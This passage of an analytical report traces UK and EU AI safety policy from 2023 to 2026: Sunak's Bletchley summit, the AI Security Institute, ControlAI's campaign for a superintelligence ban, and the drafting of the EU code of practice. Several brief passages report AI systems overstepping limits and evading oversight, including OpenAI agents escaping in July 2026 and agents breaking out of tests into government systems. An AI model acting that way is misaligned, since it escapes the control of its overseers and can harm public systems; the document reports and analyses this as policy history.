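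By October Sunak was pressing other governments to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. In a speech later that month he read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, as von der Leyen had done in September. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

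### The earlier groundwork

The British government had already written in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. The strategy came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so whoever got the subject into it did so without the attention that ChatGPT later brought to AI.

Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, described the network that might have done it. The article appeared on 7 April on the left-wing site Novara Media, and it lists several routes into government:

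- The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, had received £242,000 from donors including Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which two former civil servants had set up, was receiving more than £2 million a year, a substantial share of it from Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris.
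- Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied research. The Oxford institute had recently received $13 million from Moskovitz.
- A civil servant on a career break ran a mentoring service called Impactful Government Careers with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The service had helped start informal networks of officials interested in the far future.

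A single anonymous source in the Cabinet Office told Tiratelli that the research centres had built a "revolving door" with the civil service. Tiratelli does not name any decision that the network changed. The article's main policy example is housing, and it barely mentions AI. But Tiratelli wrote it before Sunak changed course, so it can't have been an attempt to find someone to blame for the Bletchley summit after the fact.

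The article also covered Labour for the Long Term, which had given the shadow health secretary, Wes Streeting, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group replied that it did not campaign for effective altruism or for longtermism, the view that the far future deserves much more weight in present decisions. It would say only that its donors were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity. Novara later corrected what the article said about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange had collapsed. The errors did not concern Westminster.

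Advocates clearly gained access through their early work. They may also have secured a sentence in the 2021 strategy, although no public record shows who wrote it. But the sentence had little practical effect, because ministers then spent 18 months on a policy under which regulators were to avoid hypothetical risks.

### The taskforce under investigation

In September 2023, Politico published an investigation by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later cited it when arguing that concerns about extinction risk had often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI. In October, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, compiled a dossier on the taskforce and published a shorter version in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. These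 are the main connections that Politico and The Citizens reported.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, in which two DeepMind founders invested in 2017 and 2022 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Founded Mila, a research institute that received $10m from Google in grants starting between 2016 and 2022 |
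| David Krueger | Expert researcher | $2.34m in grants from effective altruist funders, including $1.25m from Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had effective altruist funding and became a partner of the taskforce |

Most of this is well documented. The dossier links to Open Philanthropy's disclosure about Christiano. When the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later became an adviser to ARC.

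Other details are weaker. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million, but the dossier says only that he received the funding. Research grants of that size normally pay for students and computers. The dossier also suggests a link between Bengio and British public contracts. Bengio co-founded a company that ServiceNow bought, and the Crown Prosecution Service spent £9 million with DXC, a ServiceNow partner. It is hard to see how this could have affected his advice on AI.

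The Citizens inferred that extinction was on the summit's agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy", but the dates count against this. The government announced the advisory board in September, three months after Sunak had announced the summit. Hogarth's appointment also came after the summit was announced. He had already published his views in an essay, so choosing him shows that Sunak was at least comfortable with them by then. Clifford is the main exception, since he was already helping to set up the taskforce in early June.

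Big Tech and the effective altruists also wanted different things. Bengio's institute took money from Google, but he signed the pause letter, which Google's leaders did not. That autumn he backed binding European rules for foundation models while Google was trying to weaken them. The dossier also leaves out the board members from the security services, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

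One reason the government recruited people like Christiano was that hardly anyone outside the AI companies had tested models for dangerous capabilities. His organization, ARC, had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Effective altruist donors had funded much of the field while others ignored it, so when the government suddenly wanted experts on extreme risks, many of those available had received that money. This gave the donors real influence over who was qualified to advise the government, and that influence did not require a plot to infiltrate it.

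The questions about conflicts of interest still deserved an answer. Byline Times asked the technology department whether Christiano kept a financial stake in OpenAI, whose models the taskforce would study, but got no response. The government had said that Hogarth and the department were responsible for managing his conflicts, and that normal departmental rules would apply to all appointments, but it did not explain what this meant in practice. Neither publication printed a reply from Clifford, Bengio, Krueger or Christiano, or reported asking them for one.

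### Chief executives, Brexit and ChatGPT

ChatGPT best explains why a prime minister was spending time on AI at all. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) says that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced his plans, and were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots. But the white paper came out four months after ChatGPT and still treated hypothetical risks as a distraction. White papers take a long time to clear, so this one may have been out of date. Even so, ChatGPT's popularity does not explain why the government took up extinction risk in particular, since in Italy the same product led to a temporary ban over data privacy.

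The timing fits the company leaders better than the advocates. The leaders issued a joint statement with Sunak that included the words "existential threats", which is more direct evidence than any investigation found about the advocates. Sunak must have found it easier to take the danger seriously when the people building the technology were telling him about it. Their motives are a separate dispute, but what followed put little burden on them, since they agreed to share models voluntarily and faced no new law.

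AI safety advocates may have reached Sunak through these executives. All three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and researchers worried about extinction risk had been arguing about it with the companies for years.

Sunak later went to work for one of the companies, Anthropic. In September 2025 ACOBA, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, cleared him to become a paid, part-time senior adviser. In *Business appointment application* (2025), the committee called him "the driving force" behind the summit and accepted that his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. But his only recorded meeting with Anthropic while in office was the one in May 2023, which its competitors also attended, and the committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job. It barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until two years after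 he left office, and limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said his pay would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded.

The committee based its finding largely on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it, not on its own investigation. Still, a job offered more than two years later is poor evidence about Sunak's reasons in 2023.

Sunak also wanted a role for Britain, which had left the EU and had no vote on the AI Act. Neither von der Leyen nor Biden had convened the world summit that MEPs asked for in April, so Sunak held one. The guests included the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, though GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) judged that Sunak's interview with Elon Musk was the biggest draw. This ambition explains why Sunak held a summit better than it explains why he chose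 extinction as a subject. But extinction suited him as a host because it called for international talks, no other government had claimed it, and he could discuss it without first passing a law at home.

Britain would probably have held an AI summit in 2023 even without the advocates' efforts. They had more influence on its subject, because they had spent years developing the argument that the executives repeated and training the people Hogarth then hired.

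### What came out of Bletchley

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It named problems of control as one possible cause, but did not use the word "extinction". Sunak had been asking for the phrase "catastrophic harm" since at least October, so the wording was a success for the British government.

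The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the technology department that tests advanced models. In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, the UK government called the institute the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind. The leading companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, and the institute inherited that arrangement but had no legal right to access.

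Sunak had said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming year, came five days after the summit and included none on frontier AI. PoliticsHome reported in early 2024 that some parliamentarians were asking how the government would deliver what it had agreed at Bletchley. Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto that year but has not legislated either.

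Fear of extinction had mostly changed what politicians said in Brussels, but in London it also led the government to set up an institution with staff and a budget. Still, by the end of 2023 the EU had delivered more for advocates who wanted binding duties on companies, even though its lawmakers spoke far less about extinction.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, told Security Matters that the focus "from the start has been on security". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised a new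 partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, on the grounds that frontier models could themselves endanger national security.

The institute continued to work on the advocates' main concern. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, the minister still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). But ministers continued to describe the institute as a source of evidence. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that rules for nearly all AI should apply where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was close to the government's 2022 policy.

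By 2026 the institute had a good technical record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with creating Inspect, a testing tool that other countries' institutes use. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that saw Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another speaker replied that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen.

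The arrangement failed a more direct test in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had examined them. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. An American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Trump administration reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*), but the institute had lost its early access for 17 days and could do nothing about it.

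In July, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the AI Security Institute. In September they complained that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access, help build a British industry of AI testers and study neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) went further. The MPs praised the institute's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator", and identified ten gaps in British policy. Britain has no legal power to demand access to models or halt a release, and does not require companies to report incidents. The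 committee wants ministers to fill these gaps and place a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

New powers would help if a company refused to cooperate, but they would not have settled the September dispute, because the obstacle was another government. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law might have left Anthropic to choose between a legal demand from the British government and a request from the White House.

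The AI Security Institute has more influence over what the prime minister hears than any campaign group has had. At the end of November 2026, its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the second Labour prime minister since Sunak, that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). One of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said he wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He could also point to a cyberattack with signs of AI assistance that had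 forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before.

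## How did ControlAI win over British parliamentarians, and what has it achieved?

In December 2024 ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 93 MPs and peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In September one of the signatories introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. ControlAI has been good at persuading backbenchers, but ministers refused to support the bill and Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

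### From a cold email to a bill

About three of ControlAI's staff work on the British Parliament. lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, describe its method as a funnel. Staff write to politicians they don't know and offer a briefing. At the briefing they explain why some researchers think AI could wipe out humanity, and ask the politician to sign a short statement. ControlAI then puts the politician's name and photograph on its website. Later it makes bigger requests, such as a speech, an amendment or a bill, and helps to write them.

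Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, has done nearly all of this. He signed the statement and wrote an article for the website LabourList in December 2025 (Sobel (2025), *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*). He tabled an amendment in March 2026 and introduced the bill in September.

ControlAI reports more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after one. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different uncommitted politician, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories, more than a third of the total, must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Some signed by email, and some signed in person before the briefing had started. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails,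 which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures. The rest suggest that the campaign succeeded partly by finding politicians who were already worried and giving them something to sign.

### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* consists of three short, cleverly written paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. This is true, so a politician can sign without claiming to share the fear. The second praises specialised AI for its use in science and medicine, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". "Would" is the boldest word in the statement, but the claim is about security, on which MPs are used to taking a firm line. The third says Britain can have the benefits of AI by "delivering on its promise"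 of binding regulation.

Labour had made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without rebelling, and a Conservative could sign and point out that the government had not kept it. The supporters include John McDonnell on Labour's left, Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right, four Green MPs, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford.

The statement doesn't mention a ban or specify what the binding rules should contain. lgonza describes the signatories as recognising the risk of extinction, but signing it doesn't commit them to that view. The 125 signatures are good evidence that many politicians want some regulation and are willing to be associated with a warning about extinction, but weak evidence that they support ControlAI's full programme.

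### Is 125 a lot?

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and placed its recruitment speed "at or near the top". Their closest comparison is Zero Hour, a small group that has been seeking support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. ControlAI's 125 names in 16 months work out at about 94 a year, against Zero Hour's 45.

The comparison looks different if one counts only the same kinds of politician. The yearly rates below come from lgonza's totals.

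| Campaign and who signed | Names | Period | Names per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum, MPs only | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
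| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law, MPs only | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI and Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate. ControlAI's lead comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. These supporters are useful, but peers never face an election, and the devolved legislatures don't vote on Westminster bills.

The campaigns also asked for different things. Zero Hour's supporters backed a specific bill, while ControlAI's endorsed a general call for rules. Signing the Big Ask's motion was easier than either, since it only meant adding a name to a parliamentary list. ControlAI's figures cover its first 16 months, when a campaign can still recruit the most sympathetic politicians. Zero Hour's average includes years after those politicians had already signed up, so it would be fairer to compare ControlAI with Zero Hour's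 first 16 months.

ControlAI also did not clearly recruit more parliamentarians per staff member than Zero Hour. With three people working on Parliament, ControlAI gained about 23 MPs and peers per person per year. Zero Hour, with one or two, gained between 22 and 45. But Zero Hour could also ask more than 75,000 registered supporters to press their MPs, while ControlAI did most of its recruiting without that kind of help.

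lgonza's best argument is that ControlAI had a much stranger cause to sell. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started, and a YouGov poll had found 61 per cent support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. By contrast, lgonza counts only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. This is fair up to a point. However, a British prime minister had read out such a statement in a speech in 2023 and held a summit on the subject, and the next governing party had promised binding rules. ControlAI was selling an odd idea to a Parliament that had heard a good deal about it already.

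The Big Ask won over 64 per cent of MPs, and a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign launched. By comparison, ControlAI had won over about 7 per cent of MPs after 16 months, and the government has not promised a bill.

### The Lords debates

The two Lords debates that ControlAI credits to its coalition took place in January 2026. Both were short debates of a kind that ends without a vote. The peers who opened them thanked ControlAI by name.

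Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he was "particularly grateful" for ControlAI's support in preparing his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests are close to ControlAI's own programme.

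But Fairfax was interested in the subject well before ControlAI approached anybody in Parliament. He said he had first spoken about it in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and again two years before the debate. He took the wording of his question from a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI systems might "evade human oversight and control". ControlAI probably made his speech sharper and may have encouraged him to ask for the debate, but he might have asked for one anyway.

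Seven of the first nine speakers are on ControlAI's list of supporters. Several quoted the same warnings, and Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because others had already used them. The speakers may have been working from similar briefings, although these were also the best-known quotations on the subject.

Not all the supporters made ControlAI's case. Baroness Kidron said AI would escape human control because people had built systems for which no one was responsible, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". She spent most of her time on Britain's dependence on American firms, and cited a £240 million defence contract for Palantir. Baroness Foster mentioned unregulated talking teddy bears. Baroness Bennett, a Green who isn't on the list, said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked about power cuts instead.

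Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking for plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Hansard). The Bishop of Hereford also urged ministers to support a moratorium (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI*, 2026). Another peer called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, saying the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president (Hansard).

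Hunt's model was the Warnock committee on in vitro fertilisation. According to the Church Times, he argued that the committee had helped to set a global standard long before the science made the practice possible. This is slightly inaccurate, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before the committee began work. A better precedent for what Hunt wanted is the committee's proposal of a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, which came about three decades before scientists could keep embryos alive for nearly that long.

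The government was not persuaded. Three days before the second debate, it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). During the debate, a minister argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). On 3 February, Baroness Berger, another of ControlAI's supporters, asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong offered no new policy, but replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with a significant effect on the economy and national security (Hansard).

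ControlAI wasn't the only group helping parliamentarians with speeches. In December 2025, the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, thanked PauseAI (Hansard).

### An off switch for data centres

On 18 March Sobel tabled an amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would let the secretary of state order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The secretary of state would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

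Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs, including McDonnell and Swayne, sponsored NC12. Lord Goldsmith, another ControlAI supporter, had asked in the January debate whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms "as with nuclear power plants", so the idea was already circulating among its supporters.

The power would apply only within Britain, so a minister could not use it to switch off a model running in Texas. But NC12 was easier to defend than a ban, because under it ministers would prepare for an emergency without first having to settle whether superintelligence was possible.

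lgonza calls NC12 the first time that Parliament has "considered" binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but the same passage says the House had not yet considered it. Any MP can table an amendment, which puts it on the order paper and no more.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI published its draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban anyone in Britain from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and would give the state powers to monitor and restrict work leading up to one. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders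 could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

The bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Because this definition barely refers to intelligence, it avoids an argument about how to measure it, but it creates two other problems. A system that was exceptionally good at hacking might meet the definition even if it was very bad at everything else. Prosecutors would also have to show that a system was capable of defeating the authorities, and they might not find that out until it had done so. In practice, the bill would therefore work mainly through its monitoring and its limits on earlier work.

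Sobel made the case in terms of sovereignty. "Colleagues, we need to take back control," he told MPs, borrowing the Brexit campaign's slogan. He called superintelligence a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", language that would fit a speech about Russia or China.

The letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, followed three days later, and ControlAI published it. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement is, because the signatories specify what they want. But fewer Westminster lawmakers signed it than had signed the statement by May.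 Some supporters of binding rules evidently didn't sign up for a ban, though a few may not have seen the request.

The bill's second reading, the first real debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. MPs consider backbench bills on only a few Fridays, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind others. If time runs out, one MP can block a bill by shouting "object". There seems to be no published account of a debate on Sobel's bill that day, so most likely MPs never reached it or one of them objected.

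### Has Britain already banned it?

Ministers have given several answers to calls for an AI law. In July, when a peer asked about AI legislation, the government pointed to its planned "regulation for growth" bill and the AI Security Institute (Hansard). In September it said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)).

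At Labour's party conference that autumn, Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about the claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers may train a model on material that they own or have licensed, so copyright makes training expensive and difficult but not illegal. Developers who copy material without permission risk being sued by its owners, but are unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest that British courts have come to testing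 the question. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

Getty's experience shows the larger problem with Narayan's argument, which is that copyright law would do little to stop a company from training a model in America and then running it in a British data centre. Sobel's bill would cover this because it bans operating a superintelligence as well as developing one.

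The argument about infrastructure is stronger. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that some British data centre projects face waits of 15 years for a connection to the electricity grid. But the government regards these delays as a problem to fix, and if it fixes them, Narayan's ban will disappear.

At the same conference, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a new global code. The letter of 11 September had asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, so this looks like a partial success for the advocates. But the presidency was an obvious place for any prime minister to raise AI, and Burnham did not adopt the ban.

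### Three committees

Select committees, which examine the work of government, took up AI safety in earnest that autumn. Their members and ControlAI's supporters are both publicly listed, so comparing the two lists gives a rough test of ControlAI's influence.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has the most ControlAI supporters. Its chair, Sobel, is on ControlAI's list, as are Swayne, Afzal Khan and Lord Alton. They are four of the 12 members named in the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence. On 14 September, six days after Sobel introduced his bill, it called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott (2026), *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Yet its report deals largely with discrimination,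 privacy and the right to a remedy, the traditional concerns of digital-rights groups.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September. The first subject in its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

The third is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and only one of its 11 members, Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list. In September the committee asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether safety testing and incident reporting should be compulsory (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)), and on 13 October it questioned all four companies. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists no witnesses from ControlAI. The first panel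 included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, and Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, so the committee heard the advocates' central worry from people who had worked in the industry. When it announced a longer inquiry the next day, it cited whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

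This committee, with one ControlAI supporter, produced the report closest to what ControlAI wants. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British policy:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
- no legal power to demand access to models;
- no independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models;
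- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights;
- inadequate rules on liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth gap matters most to anyone who fears losing control of AI, because a dangerous system could act before the company sells it. Narayan had said in April that rules for nearly all AI should apply at the point of use, which would leave the period before sale uncovered.

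The report's summary doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, and the lack of a ban isn't among the gaps it identifies. The summary cites agents that broke out of tests and entered government systems, and the opening pages rely on MI5, the OECD and the committee's own hearings. The committee does want an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

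| ControlAI's request | The committee's view | The government's position by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for the most powerful models | Agrees, and wants a legal duty to prevent harm | No bill, but options "under consideration" |
| A power to shut systems down | Wants a power to restrict or halt deployment | No such power |
| A ban on superintelligence | Not among its ten gaps | Opposed to Sobel's bill |
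| An international agreement | Wants a convention on AI safety | Will seek an agreement through the G20 |

The committees' remits explain some of the pattern, since a human rights committee will naturally focus on human rights. But if ControlAI's briefings had been the main influence on the committees, the committee with four supporters would probably have gone further on frontier AI than the committee with one.

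### Before and after July

ControlAI had 19 months to influence Parliament before OpenAI's agents escaped. It gained access to many backbenchers but had almost no access to ministers. It also had some effect on the agenda. Fairfax might have secured his debate without help, but Hunt, a Labour peer, took the unusual step of asking his own government about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he said openly that ControlAI was supporting him. None of this changed the government's plans, and on 16 July it was still offering a bill to make regulation friendlier to growth.

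By late November, a select committee had questioned officials and the leading companies, MPs had asked for powers to halt models, and Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic and further incidents added to the pressure. This sequence suggests that events influenced Parliament more than the briefings had. ControlAI's earlier work still helped, because when MPs wanted to respond, the group had a bill ready, an MP willing to introduce it and several dozen colleagues willing to sign a letter. Without ControlAI, there would probably still have been a Commons inquiry into AI safety in autumn 2026, but no bill to ban superintelligence.

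ControlAI wrote that bill, but has yet to get its wording into anything that binds a company. Labour promised regulation before ControlAI first approached a parliamentarian, and has not kept that promise. Rough notes that ministers did take new powers to regulate AI in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Those powers are aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used them by October.

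## Have the advocates held their ground in the EU since the AI Act passed?

The advocates have held their ground on frontier AI and gained some on outside testing. In the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, makers of the most advanced models promise to check them for loss of control and to let independent evaluators test them. The AI Act itself requires no outside testing. When the EU postponed a large part of the Act in 2026, it kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The advocates can't take full credit, because sympathetic researchers drafted the code and European manufacturers had more to gain from delaying other parts of the law.

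### The people who wrote the code

The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so the code had to supply the specifics. In September 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for applying the Act, named 13 independent experts to lead four drafting groups, according to the announcement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced.

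Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. He had signed both open letters of 2023 and argued for binding rules during the trilogue. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who ran an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. A vice-chair of the group on risk assessment had helped build the institute's technical team. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who had written a book on the power of technology companies, chaired the group on how AI companies govern themselves.

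None of the 13 worked for FLI, The Future Society or Pour Demain. But as in London a year earlier, a government wanted experts on extreme risks from AI, and many of those available already shared the advocates' worries. I suspect this mattered more than any submission from the advocates.

### Which risks made the list

Nearly 1,000 people joined the process. Safety organisations pressed for outside testing. Digital-rights groups wanted companies to check for discrimination and threats to democracy, and writers wanted to know whose books had trained the models. The companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

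A company that signs the code has to assess every risk on its list of systemic risks. The second draft, from December 2024, split the risks into a compulsory list and a much weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional category, and the third draft, from March 2025, moved it there.

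| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Companies must consider it, but may conclude that it isn't systemic |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Optional | Optional | The same |

Politicians who had negotiated the Act were angry about the code's third draft. Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Spain's former minister Carme Artigas and five others wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they said that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", and noted that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

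They were right about that, but the drafters relied on the part of the same definition that limits systemic risks to those specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". They read this as excluding bias in a hiring tool, because much weaker models are biased too, but including escape from human control, because only a very capable model could do it.

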